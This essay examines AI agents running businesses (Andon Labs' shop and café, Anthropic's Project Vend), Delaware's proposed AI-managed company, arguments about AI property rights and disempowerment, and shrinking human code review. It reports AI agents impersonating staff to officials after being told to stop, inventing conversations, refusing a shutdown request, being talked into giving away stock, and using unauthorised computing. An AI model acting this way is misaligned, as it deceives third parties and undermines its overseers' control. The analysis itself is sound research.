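An AI agent that runs a shop can decide how to spend its budget, but only while the people who provided the money allow it. Since 2025 a few companies have put agents in this position, largely to find out what would go wrong. Most of the trials involve Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests the safety of AI agents by giving them real businesses to run.

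### How an agent comes to control money

A person or company can give an AI agent control of resources without giving it ownership. The owner gives the agent a goal, a sum of money, tools for paying and sending messages, and authority over things such as prices, stock and staff. The goal and the limits usually go into a *system prompt*, the standing instructions that an AI model receives before anything else. The agent then works in a loop, in which it reads new messages and sales figures, chooses an action, carries it out with one of its tools, and reads the result. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the agent also has to save notes and look them up later.

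Andon Labs signed a three-year lease for a shop called Andon Market and gave an AI agent named Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company told Luna to open a store and make a profit. Luna hired the staff and monitors the shop through security cameras, email and a phone line. It also chooses the products and sets the prices, according to Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). Luna found, instructed and paid the painters as well (Blooloop, *Andon Market*). Andon Labs remains the tenant and legal employer because an AI agent cannot itself own a business, though Delaware has a proposal for companies run by AI agents.

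Mona, the AI agent in charge of the company's café in Stockholm, missed its main wholesaler's order deadline five times, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. It made up for this with expensive emergency orders from a grocery delivery service, one of which arrived at five in the morning. Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) describes what is probably the same delivery. It was a Sunday, the café was locked, and the driver had no key, no door code and nowhere to leave the boxes, so a barista had to come in on a day off.

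Mona made the decisions, but the food reached the kitchen only because the barista gave up a free morning. As long as an agent needs people for physical tasks such as opening the door, workers can still influence the outcome by refusing to help.

### Vending machines, simulated and real

Andon Labs started with a simulation, *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), in which AI models run a vending machine by ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Each task is simple, but it is hard to do all of them sensibly over a run of more than 20 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. A later version covers a full simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, a model's score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs. *MerchantBench* applies the same idea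 to an online shop, where the results of a decision may take a short or a long time to appear.

These scores come close to measuring the ability to build up money over time, which resource power requires. But the money is imaginary, and simulated customers can do only what the programmers thought of, whereas real customers turned out to be more inventive.

In *Project Vend*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put an agent in charge of a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month in the spring of 2025. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, and staff called it Claudius. The shop consisted of a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Claudius started with a sum of money and was told it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It chose the products, set the prices and decided when to restock. Andon Labs employees filled the fridge for an hourly fee and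 also acted as the wholesaler, without telling the agent.

Claudius lost money. It turned down $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online. One employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, and others then wanted them too. Claudius bought a large number of metal cubes and sold them at a loss. It also gave Anthropic employees a 25 per cent discount, although they made up nearly all its customers. When one of them pointed this out, it announced an end to discount codes but brought them back within days.

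The customers therefore had unusual influence over this shop. They could often get a lower price by asking, which does not work on an ordinary vending machine. If anyone lost influence, it was the owner, who had asked for a profit. The agent itself had little bargaining power. It once invented a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee, and when a real employee corrected it, it threatened to find another restocking service. It had no way to do so, because its email tool could not send real emails.

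Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a follow-up with the same title, covers the second phase, which ran for several months on newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5. Anthropic added a second machine in San Francisco and others in New York and London. Claudius could now always see what it had paid for each item, and it could collect payment before ordering. It also had to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. Anthropic considers required procedures like this one among the most effective changes. The business started to make money, and loss-making weeks became rare.

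Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI manager named Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but Cash approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic suspects that the business made money in spite of Cash. Both agents ran on the same underlying model and had many of the same blind spots. This is a reason to doubt that companies can replace an AI system's human supervisors with a second copy of the same system.

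People also kept more control in this phase than "AI-run shop" implies. Claudius could not pay suppliers, so it had to check with a human before every purchase. When someone reported thefts, it offered a member of staff a job as security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. A colleague then pointed out that it had no authority to hire. Staff also convinced it that they had elected an employee named Mihir as chief executive, and the people running the project had to put Cash back in charge.

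Anthropic let journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* test a vending machine run by an AI agent in their newsroom. The journalists talked the agent into giving away its entire stock, and the business went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

### Andon Market and the Stockholm café

Andon Market opened in San Francisco on 1 April 2026 and sells books, candles, prints, games and its own branded goods. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in the name of Luna, the shop's AI agent, describes Luna making dozens of decisions a day about suppliers, prices, orders and rotas, most of them without human input. Luna turns to "the Board" when a tool breaks or the strategy is unclear. The post is weak evidence of Luna's independence, because it is a language model's description of itself and was a reply to sceptics who had asked for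 logs separating human decisions from the agent's. Still, the odd choice of stock suggests that nobody at Andon Labs was correcting every order.

By August the shop's balance had fallen from $100,000 to $61,200, according to Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers*. Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson blamed Luna's lenient management, but rent may have mattered more. The rent was $7,500 a month, according to The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?*, so four months' rent would equal about three-quarters of the loss if it came out of the same balance. A reporter from the news site SFGate who visited in September found no customers.

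The Stockholm café opened in mid-April 2026. Its AI agent, Mona, ran on Google's Gemini. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that Mona arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff, obtained a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. In its first two weeks the café took in 44,000 kronor, or about $4,700. One customer paid $952 so that 300 people could have free coffee, and a startup paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months. If the total includes these two deals, they made up more than a quarter of it.

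Mona was much worse at routine ordering. It bought 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove, 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves, and tinned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. The baristas put the strangest purchases on a shelf they called the Hall of Shame. Hanna Petersson, who works on the project at Andon Labs, said the agent can't take an old order into account once it drops out of the text the model can process at one time.

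Most of the money was soon gone:

- In May, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *The barista is human* (2026) reported sales of just over $5,700 and less than $5,000 left from a budget of more than $21,000. Much of the spending was on one-time setup costs.
- In June, a screen in the café showed 18,486 kronor left of 300,000 (about $28,000), a loss of nearly 94 per cent. The two reports disagree about the starting sum.
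- In November, Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*, found that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days. On many days the fees for running the AI model were as high as the takings or higher.

On those days the café's sales did not cover the cost of its AI manager, let alone its baristas. Ten coffees would not pay for a human manager either, so the shortfall has more to do with a lack of customers than with the price of AI.

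### Andon Labs' claims and the losses

Lukas Petersson told a conference of executives in June 2026 that the AI-run vending machine at Anthropic was doing so well after six months that it had become "a bit boring", according to *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026). A year on, he doubted that humans could do much better. He guessed that AI could fully replace people at a vending business now, at a company like Walmart in two years and in health care in five. Andon Labs' job advert (*Andon Labs*, Y Combinator) calls the first machine "a huge hit".

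The claims and the losses mostly concern different businesses. Petersson's strongest claim is about vending machines, and Anthropic's account also shows a clear improvement there. Petersson told the same audience that cafés and shops are messier because they involve contractors, baristas and city regulators. Sales are small even for vending machines. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) lists seven machines with a little over $14,000 in total sales, and notes that this is not profit. Petersson's description of businesses with no human decision-makers is harder to accept, because a human had to approve every purchase in the second phase of Project Vend, and Andon Labs intervened in the most serious decision Luna has made about an employee.

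Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for Andon Market except as marketing for the startup. Andon Labs says that the café is a controlled environment for finding out how agents fail, and by that standard a loss can be money well spent. The businesses do not support themselves, which matters for the question of influence because it means that a company is choosing to keep both agents in their positions. The café was still open in November although it had almost run out of money in June and had never made a profit, so Andon Labs has probably put in more money.

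Some of the burden falls on people who never agreed to take part. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, objects that suppliers and the police have to deal with Mona's mistakes. Mona also wrote to the alcohol licensing department in the name of an Andon Labs employee, because it reasoned that officials would answer a person faster. After the company told it to stop, it did the same in another employee's name.

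### How Luna came to dismiss an employee

On 14 August 2026, Andon Labs announced that Luna had decided to fire an employee. As far as the company knew, this was the first time an AI boss had done so. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written a staff handbook that required a formal written warning after three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days and allowed dismissal for repeated lateness. But the handbook disappeared from Luna's memory, so Luna did not apply the rule.

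Accounts differ on what Luna did instead. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) reports that Luna routinely forgave the lateness, while Stan describes months of increasingly serious warnings and extra training. Barmann reports that Luna once approved a trip to buy snacks on the company card and then withdrew its approval, but the worker went anyway.

People at Andon Labs eventually stepped in and asked Luna to make "a deep memory search" for its guidelines, then to consider whether the employee was "really the right fit". Luna first proposed a formal warning, then recommended dismissal. A human team reviewed the recommendation. According to Pirate Wires' *The first human fired by AI* (2026), Luna thought it best to break the news in a conversation, so a person told the employee.

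Andon Labs had formal control over the dismissal because it was the legal employer. It also had effective control, because if it had wanted to keep the worker, the worker would have stayed whatever Luna recommended. Luna had at most some influence. If Luna had recommended another warning, the company might have accepted this for the sake of the experiment, or it might have asked again.

Luna had more influence over the timing. Petersson thinks a human manager would have fired the worker much earlier, so the worker probably kept the job longer because an AI agent was in charge. Even this influence depended on Andon Labs, which could have stepped in sooner.

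The wording of the request also matters. Most managers would say no if asked whether someone who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts was the right fit. Andon Labs replayed the case with other AI models and reported that the most advanced ones reached the same verdict, while weaker ones hesitated more. The agreement among the most advanced models suggests that the attendance record and the question may have largely determined the answer. A replay in which nobody mentions the handbook would better test whether agents fire people on their own initiative.

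Human review worked here because the reviewers had only one case, plenty of time and full authority to refuse. If a chain of 500 shops used the same agent, its personnel officer could end up like the loan officer with 300 recommendations a day, in control formally but not in practice. At the shop's launch, Andon Labs promised that "for now" nobody's livelihood would depend on an AI's judgement alone.

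The staff have not had a harsh boss so far. One of Luna's employees told Pirate Wires that it was "the easiest job I've ever had" and worried more about the shop's failure to make money. Petersson expects this to change if companies keep training models to pursue goals more ruthlessly. Agents trained this way might be more profitable but worse to work for.

### What would turn a budget into lasting power

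An agent that can spend $100,000 has resource power only until the money runs out or the owner takes the money back. To keep that power, it would have to make a profit, reinvest it, spread to more businesses and stay in place even if people wanted to remove it.

Profit comes first because an agent that keeps losing money will use up its budget. Luna lost nearly $39,000 in about four and a half months, and at that rate its remaining money would last about seven more. By contrast, an agent that started with $10,000, earned 5 per cent a month and reinvested all of it would have about $18,000 after a year and more than $100,000 after four. Only the second phase of Project Vend came near this pattern, and during that phase staff from Anthropic and Andon Labs still delivered goods, stacked shelves and rescued the agents from bad deals.

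The agents bought new stock, as any shop must, but none clearly decided to expand by reinvesting what it had earned. Anthropic decided to give Claudius machines in New York and London because Anthropic's employees there felt left out.

Andon Labs expanded from one office machine to seven, then to a shop and a café, and in September 2026 it announced that it was opening its platform to others. The software costs little to copy, but every new shop also needs a lease, stock and someone to carry boxes. The copies do not automatically combine into one powerful agent, because each works with its own owner's money. But Anthropic warns that agents built on similar models could go wrong for similar reasons, with effects that spread through the economy.

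People could still remove all of these agents. The clearest evidence is from Stockholm, where Andon Labs switched the café's AI manager, Mona, from Gemini to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to compare how the two ran the café. The name stayed the same, but this was in effect a new manager. The barista Kajetan Grzelczak noticed that Mona, previously relaxed, had begun to count boxes and ask why a table had not ordered cinnamon buns. A person could also easily take over, since the baristas already make the coffee and plenty of people know how to run a café.

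Making an agent follow a particular instruction was harder, as Mona's second impersonation shows. Another Andon Labs agent, Vendo, refused when a *Fortune* journalist asked it to shut itself down and hand control to a human. This was probably less alarming than it sounds, because the journalists were trying to trick Vendo, which had also rejected their forged letter on hotel notepaper. An agent that gave up its post whenever a customer asked would be useless. It would have been far more serious if Vendo had refused the same request from Andon Labs, although the company could still have cancelled the card and switched the agent off.

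The AI agents in these shops and cafés used resources that people chose to give them. Anthropic warned in 2025 that more intelligent and autonomous systems might have reason to acquire resources without human oversight. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating used computing resources that nobody had granted them.

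## Delaware's proposal for companies run by AI agents

Andon Labs holds the lease, bank card and employment contracts for Luna's shop. Officials in Delaware, the legal home of more than two million businesses, have proposed a kind of company that would be managed by an AI agent and hold leases, cards and contracts in its own name.

### What legal personality adds to a budget

A legal person is anyone or anything that can have its own legal rights and duties. Every human being is one, and so are companies, charities and city councils. A company can own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued. It also continues to exist after its founders retire or die.

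Suppose a woman gives her nephew $50,000 to run a bakery for her. The money is still hers, she owes the rent, and if she goes bankrupt, her creditors can take the ovens. If she puts the money into a company and makes her nephew its manager, the company owns the ovens, so her creditors can claim her shares but not the ovens. A customer with food poisoning normally has to claim against the company rather than her. She can still dismiss her nephew, but the company continues to exist if she dies, so the bakery can stay open.

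An AI agent could take the nephew's place without becoming a legal person itself. The company would have the rights, and the agent would decide how to use them. The agent's influence would depend on who could replace it, change its instructions or close the company.

### How the proposed company would work

Delaware's legislature passed a resolution on testing AI agents in corporate governance, and a subcommittee of the Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission (2025) began to design a *regulatory sandbox*. This is a supervised trial in which a state lets firms try something new and may waive some rules. The resulting draft bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware General Assembly, 2 June 2026), would create the artificial intelligence company, or AIC.

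An AI agent would manage the AIC's affairs "without routine human supervision or intervention" and would have to keep a signed record of everything it did. The AIC could have any lawful purpose except banking. Spotlight Delaware, a local news site, asked the bill's main drafter, the lawyer John Mark Zeberkiewicz, whether an AIC could run a small nuclear power plant. Zeberkiewicz laughed and said "fair enough", but did not think a company would do this.

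Each AIC would have exactly one owner, called its member, who would receive the profits. In general the member could be an individual or a Delaware company. During the trial, however, every AIC would belong to another company or a similar body rather than directly to a person, because only legal entities could apply to join and the applicant would have to become the member. The draft requires a human contact for the regulators and a human representative of the member, but neither would have to approve the agent's actions.

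The member would keep a good deal of control. It would choose the agent and could change the agent's abilities and training, rewrite the company's stated purpose, or close the company at any time. Under the June draft, only the member could start a lawsuit to enforce the company's rights. This conflicts with *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026), an article promoting the plan, which says an AIC could sue at its agent's direction.

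The member could not permanently take over the agent's job. If the agent stopped managing the company, the member would have to run the business temporarily and appoint another AI agent within 30 days. A court could dissolve an AIC that went without an agent for longer. A member who no longer trusted any AI to manage the business would have to close the company or move the business into an ordinary one.

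An AIC would have "perpetual duration", but it would dissolve as soon as it had no member, for example because the member went bankrupt. The agent therefore could not keep the company going alone. However, a member could sell the AIC to another eligible owner, and corporate owners have no natural lifespan. If Delaware made the scheme permanent, an AIC could last for generations.

By the counterfactual test, the member would influence whether the company existed, what it was for and which agent ran it, while the agent's choices could affect most of the daily business. Andon Labs and Luna already divide decisions in much the same way, but the proposed law would require an AI agent as manager.

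### The supervised trial

A committee with ten voting members would admit companies to the trial. These members would include the secretary of state, the attorney general, the chief justice of Delaware's supreme court and the chair of the AI Commission. The secretary of state would chair the committee and choose two of its other members. Applicants could ask for exemptions from particular state regulations, but the agency in charge of a regulation could refuse to grant an exemption from it. Criminal and consumer protection law would still apply.

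Each test could last up to 24 months, and the whole programme up to 30. Applicants would have to swear that they could switch their agent off. If the secretary of state had reasonable grounds to believe that a participant was breaking the law or harming the public, they could suspend it at once and order its AIC dissolved. The participant could appeal to the committee but no further. Most of the AI systems that firms already use are harder for a government to shut down.

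Before dealing with anyone, an AIC would have to disclose its owner's name, the owner's protection from liability, the date the test would end and where to complain. It would also have to make clear that Delaware did not endorse it. Anyone who then dealt with the AIC would be agreeing to bring disputes only to Delaware's Court of Chancery, which decides cases without a jury.

The draft limits tests to transactions with a "counterparty", defined as a legal entity, which excludes individuals. Read literally, this would let an AIC supply candles to a chain of shops but not sell one to a passer-by. It is unclear whether the drafters meant this, because the draft's disclosures would tell counterparties how to raise a consumer complaint.

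*Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) points out that records companies gave the regulators would be exempt from Delaware's freedom of information law. The committee would have to publish a final report but could choose whether to publish anything earlier. If an AIC did badly, the public might have to rely mostly on the committee's account to judge why.

According to Quinn, nobody had introduced the bill in the legislature as of 19 November 2026. Spotlight Delaware expects this to happen in 2027. The bill would need a three-fifths vote in each house because it would impose a tax of $1,000 a year on each AIC. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that James Comer, the Republican chairman of the US House Oversight Committee, has asked Delaware's governor for documents on safety and industry involvement,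 and has warned that the inquiry could lead to federal limits on what states do with AI.

Some of the people behind the proposal stand to gain from it. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, the secretary of state who would run the trial, wrote the promotional article with John Nay, who heads Norm Ai, the company that leads the state's private partnership on the plan. *Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026) calls this overlap "the catch". Delaware already earns more than $2 billion a year from company taxes and fees, about a third of its revenue, and Patibanda-Sanchez told the AI Commission that a new type of company would be a "huge benefit" to the state's income.

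### Who would pay for harm

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that agents will do business whatever the law does, and that a legal identity would give people harmed by them someone to sue. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the subcommittee, likewise told its members that nobody is clearly accountable when an agent's transaction goes wrong. But in many cases somebody is clearly accountable. If a badly stacked shelf at Andon Market fell on a customer, the customer could sue Andon Labs. An AIC would give the customer a new company to sue, but it would also protect the company behind it.

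The member's protection from liability would depend mainly on how much money the AIC had. The member would not be liable for the AIC's debts merely because it owned the AIC. It also would not be liable for the agent's acts merely because the AIC was the member's instrument, provided the AIC was "adequately capitalized" when the harm occurred. The AIC would meet that standard if its assets exceeded its debts by more than a minimum sum set by the secretary of state and it held at least that minimum in cash. The member would lose its protection if it used the AIC for fraud or deliberate lawbreaking, or let it do business that the member should have known was outside the AIC's stated purpose. The member could still be liable for its own conduct, perhaps including carelessness in choosing the agent.

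The draft addresses the question of whether software can know or intend anything by having courts presume that an AIC knew any fact its agent could derive from its training, and that the agent intended the foreseeable consequences of its acts. Developers train language models on a large part of everything ever published, so it would be hard for an AIC to argue that it didn't know a fact.

Someone who won a case against an AIC might collect only what the AIC owned. Zeberkiewicz told Spotlight Delaware that companies would join the trial for its protection from liability. According to TechSpot, Berkeley law professor Andrew Baker thinks the protection is too generous and its supporters have not justified it well enough.

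The draft may protect the member less than either of them suggests. It would require the member to keep topping up the AIC's capital, and would let the AIC's creditors enforce that duty. Suppose an AIC with $200,000 lost a lawsuit for $5 million. Its debts would exceed its assets by at least $4.8 million, so on a literal reading the member would have to put in at least that much, and the protection would be worth very little. The drafters probably don't intend this, but if the bill passes unchanged, a court may have to decide.

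### Companies with no human owners

Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, argued from 2014 that existing law might already let software control a company with no human members. His method used the limited liability company, or LLC, whose owners can write most of its rules. A person sets up an LLC as its only member, adopts an operating agreement requiring the company to do whatever a particular computer program decides, and then leaves. Under the model statute that many states have copied, an LLC dissolves after 90 days without members, but Bayern read this as a default that the operating agreement could override. Alternatively, two LLCs could own each other after their human founders had left.

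The program would not itself be a legal person, but it could act through one. Another lawyer, Matthew Scherer, doubted that courts would accept this reading, because the legislators who wrote the statutes had plainly not meant to allow it.

Nay argued in the journal *Science* in 2023 that the law in several states does not clearly stop an AI agent from operating a company with no human in charge. Patibanda-Sanchez was more cautious, telling the AI Commission that an agent might raise money or buy companies but probably could not start an LLC, because the process contains various "human touches", according to Government Technology. The Innovation Attorney notes that the draft bill would settle the matter by statute, so a court would not have to decide it for the first time during a dispute.

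The Delaware bill is stricter in one respect than the law as Bayern read it. An AIC without a member would dissolve, and its operating agreement could not override this. One AIC also could not own another, so two AICs could not own each other. However, the draft does not expressly prohibit an AIC from owning an ordinary LLC that is itself the AIC's member. The committee could presumably refuse or revoke such an arrangement if it found out.

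Other states have sought to restrict AI's legal status. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies personhood to AI, animals and features of the environment, and Utah passed a similar one in 2024. These laws might not stop an AI agent from managing a company, because they concern the AI system itself, and in both Bayern's scheme and Delaware's the legal person is the company. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would go further by barring AI systems from owning property or serving as a company's director, officer or manager.

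Even such a ban might be easy to avoid, because American states usually leave a company's internal affairs to the state where it is registered. In *Algorithmic Entities*, the law professor Lynn LoPucki warned in 2018 that states compete for registrations and companies can move easily, so no single government could do much to stop software from controlling companies. Delaware's interest in fees fits this prediction, but its draft contains far more supervision than LoPucki expected from such competition.

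### Property rights as a way to keep the peace

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein make a more radical proposal in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They would let sufficiently capable AI systems own property, make contracts and sue for harm in their own name. Their main aim is to protect people.

Their argument comes from game theory. In an example with made-up numbers, people and a powerful AI system with different goals each choose whether to attack the other. If neither attacks, each gets 2 points. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 3 and the other gets 0. If both attack, each gets 1. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does (3 rather than 2, or 1 rather than 0), so both attack and end up worse off than if neither had.

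Now suppose the two sides can trade, and trade adds 2 to what each gets from peace. Peace is then worth 4 to each side, and a side that attacks a peaceful partner gets only 3, so neither has a reason to break the peace. But if one side expects the other to attack, it still does better to attack as well (1 rather than 0), so trade makes peace possible without guaranteeing it.

Salib and Goldstein think trade with AI systems requires giving them legal rights, because an AI system has little reason to work for payment that people could take back. They trust these rights more than a promise not to switch an AI system off, since people would profit from honouring contracts but might gain nothing from keeping such a promise.

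The argument is weakest where an AI system has little to gain from trading with people. If trade added only 0.5 in the example, peace would be worth 2.5 and attacking would again be worth more. Salib and Goldstein reply that trade can benefit both sides even if one is better at everything, as when a lawyer who types quickly still hires a typist. That is sound economics, but the size of the gains remains uncertain, and the typist's wage might not cover rent if machines were bidding for the same land and energy.

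Delaware's proposal would not achieve what Salib and Goldstein want. An AIC's profits would go to its member, who could also replace the agent. The agent would own nothing, so it would have nothing to lose by breaking the law.

Their proposal would also reduce people's influence. An AI system that could keep what it earned would gain resource power of its own, which people could no longer take back by cancelling a card. Giving up that influence in exchange for a lower risk of conflict is reasonable only if the risk is serious and the rights reduce it.

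### Splitting and copying companies

Limited liability works reasonably well for human businesses partly because setting up and staffing a company takes effort. In a paper summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank argues that AI removes this constraint.

Zucca starts with how easily an owner can split up a business. If a delivery firm with $10 million in assets causes a $1 million accident, the victim gets the full amount. If the owner had divided the firm into 100 companies with $100,000 each, the victim could claim against only one of them and would get a tenth of the loss, while the other 99 carried on. A minimum capital requirement for each company helps little, because the owner can meet it for every company and still expose only a small part of the total assets to any one claim.

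Suppose all 100 companies use the same AI model, and a defect in it makes each of them cause a $1 million accident in the same week. The damage would total $100 million, and their combined assets would cover only a tenth of it. Insurance would help little, because insurers rely on accidents happening to different customers at different times. The model's developer is best placed to prevent the defect, but under current law it would pay only a small part of the damage. Zucca also criticizes capital rules like those for insurers, which require enough money to survive all but the worst year in 200. Under such rules, a company gains almost nothing by preventing a disaster rarer than that.

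According to Zucca, limited liability for AI companies could be compatible with proper care if courts added up the liability of all companies under common control, and if developers were liable for defects in their models and held the capital to pay. Delaware's draft requires neither, though the committee would review each application and could refuse an owner who applied repeatedly. The danger would grow if Delaware later let anyone form an AIC by filling in a form.

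A court can dissolve a company run by an AI agent and seize its assets, but a copy of the agent may already be running another company. Copying alone would not protect the money, because the new company would start with nothing unless somebody had moved assets into it, and courts can often reverse transfers that a debtor makes to cheat its creditors. The more lasting problem is that losing a company would deter an AI agent less than a human manager, who would also lose a salary and a reputation. A copied agent could start again the next day under another name, so regulators would have to keep track of models and the people who deploy them as well as companies.

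### Whether owning capital keeps people in charge

If AI reduces wages as a share of income, people might still support themselves and have influence through what they own. Under Delaware's draft, everything an AIC earned would ultimately belong to its member. If people owned all the members, AI agents could manage the whole economy without owning any of it.

In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that this would not be enough. Owning a factory gives someone influence only if they, or people who answer to them, decide what it makes. If AI systems choose the investments and run the companies, human owners become passive and understand less and less of what happens to their property. Most new wealth would also come from businesses that AI systems create and direct, so existing fortunes would make up a smaller share of the total.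 Europe's landed aristocrats mostly kept their estates during industrialisation but lost much of their power to factory and bank owners.

Economists can point out that passive owners already do well. Someone whose pension is in a broad index fund shares in a chipmaker's profits without needing to understand semiconductors. If many AI managers competed for investors' money, that should limit how much any of them could take for itself. People who owned shares in the new AI businesses would also grow richer along with them. The aristocrats could have done the same by selling land and buying railway shares, and some did.

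The economist Robin Hanson argues that AI systems might respect human property because they would need stable property law to deal with one another, and taking people's savings would put that law at risk. This is plausible, but there have been serious exceptions in history. For example, European settlers in North America upheld one another's land titles while taking land from the people who already lived there.

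A different concern is which people would own the capital. Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that if machines can fully replace workers, inequality will keep growing unless governments tax capital heavily. Most people could then own almost nothing, even if humans still owned everything.

### A worked example

A simple calculation can help to find out what the disagreement depends on. Suppose people hold 99 per cent of all wealth and AI agents hold 1 per cent. After spending, people's wealth grows by 3 per cent a year and the agents' by 7 per cent. The two are equal after *t* years, where

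99 × 1.03^*t* = 1 × 1.07^*t*

so *t* = ln 99 ÷ ln(1.07 ÷ 1.03), or about 121 years. The change is slow at first. After 50 years the agents hold about 6 per cent, after 100 years 31 per cent, and after 200 years 95 per cent. People are meanwhile about 36 times as rich at the crossing point as they were at the start, so this is relative disempowerment without the absolute kind.

Different assumptions give very different dates:

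| Assumption changed | Years until agents hold as much as people |
|---|---|
| None | 121 |
| Agents start with 10 per cent | 58 |
| Agents' wealth grows by 15 per cent a year | 42 |
| People's wealth grows by 5 per cent a year | 244 |
| People own 30 per cent of the agents' wealth | 145 |
| People own half or more of the agents' wealth | never |
| Both grow at the same rate | never |

The gap between the growth rates matters most, and it can arise without any difference in skill. People and agents might both earn 7 per cent a year while people spend 4 per cent of their wealth on food, houses and holidays. The result then depends on people spending more as they get richer. If they kept spending the same amount as in the first year, their share would never fall below about 98 per cent. An annual tax of about 4 per cent on the agents' wealth would also nearly close the gap.

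The outcome depends just as much on who owns the agents' wealth. If people own a fixed fraction of it, their share of all wealth falls towards that fraction but not below it. If they own all of it, their share stays at 100 per cent however fast the agents' businesses grow. The example therefore describes a danger only if the law lets AI systems own wealth, or if AI systems come to control companies that no person owns. Delaware's draft allows neither, except possibly through the loop of companies, so under it the agents would start with none of the wealth rather than 1 per cent.

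The calculation measures wealth, however, and Millidge's objection is mainly about control. The member of a single AIC could read its records, take out spare money and close it down. But a pension fund might own parts of ten thousand such companies on behalf of a million savers. Those savers would receive the profits, but if they wanted the companies to stop buying up farmland, they would need some way to agree and to make the agents comply. Selling their shares would change little if every other company had similar agents with similar plans.

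## Software teams in which AI agents write the code

Savers who own AI-run companies through a pension fund could keep all their legal rights and still be unable to steer the companies. Employees can end up in a similar position if they have to approve more work than they have time to examine. Software teams offer some of the best evidence on this because AI agents already write most of the code at some companies, and developers' tools record who proposed each change, who approved it and whether anyone commented.

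### One change from request to release

Suppose a theatre's booking website sends confirmation emails that confuse customers abroad about when the show starts. A staff member describes the problem in an issue tracker (a shared list of tasks), and a developer assigns it to an AI agent. The agent finds the relevant code, edits it, runs tests and opens a *pull request*, a proposal to merge its edits into the main version of the program. Other developers can read the edits and approve them or ask for changes. The company then releases the new version. If the change causes trouble, a developer can *revert* it, which restores the earlier code.

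The request leaves open whether the email should give the starting time in the theatre's time zone or the customer's, so the agent has to choose.

| Stage | What AI can do | How a person can still change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Request | sort complaints and suggest tasks | say which time the email should show, or drop the task |
| Drafting | choose a solution and write it | watch the agent and redirect it |
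| Testing | write and run tests, scan for faults | write a test that only one of the two solutions passes |
| Review | comment, approve or block | notice the choice and ask for the other one |
| Release | prepare the new version | delay it, or revert the change later |

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) distinguishes agents that work alongside a developer, who can interrupt at any moment, from agents that work alone and return a finished pull request. With the second kind, the developer has no say while the agent writes the code. Suppose a developer asks for an email that shows a time but doesn't specify the time zone. The agent chooses one, and the reviewer may be the first person who could notice. A reviewer who approves the change without noticing has not influenced which time the email shows, despite having formal control over it.

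### A company that ordered its developers to double their output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company paid for AI coding tools and set no limit on their use.

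The study used records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Developers started using AI at different times, so the study compared each developer's output before and after they started, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. This removes the effect of anything that affected everyone at once, such as pressure from the order. Other causes are still possible, because developers chose when to start and may have changed other habits then.

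Output rose from 21.2 pull requests per active developer per month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. A developer's output rose by about 12 per cent when they started using AI and grew further with use, to about one and a half times the earlier level. The rest of the doubling came from a rise across all developers at the same time in early 2026, and the study doesn't show how much of that rise came from AI. The median pull request also grew, from 35 to 61 lines, so developers were not simply splitting their work into smaller pieces.

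Human review did not keep up with the growth in pull requests. The company's pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them rose 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share that at least one other person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39 to 21 per cent. The share that received automated AI review rose from about 19 to about 84 per cent.

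Reviewers ended up commenting on more pull requests, though on a smaller percentage of them. For every 100 pull requests before the order, reviewers commented on about 39, and 11 had no human reviewer. By the end there were about 310. Reviewers commented on roughly 65 of these, while 99 had no human reviewer, about nine times as many as before.

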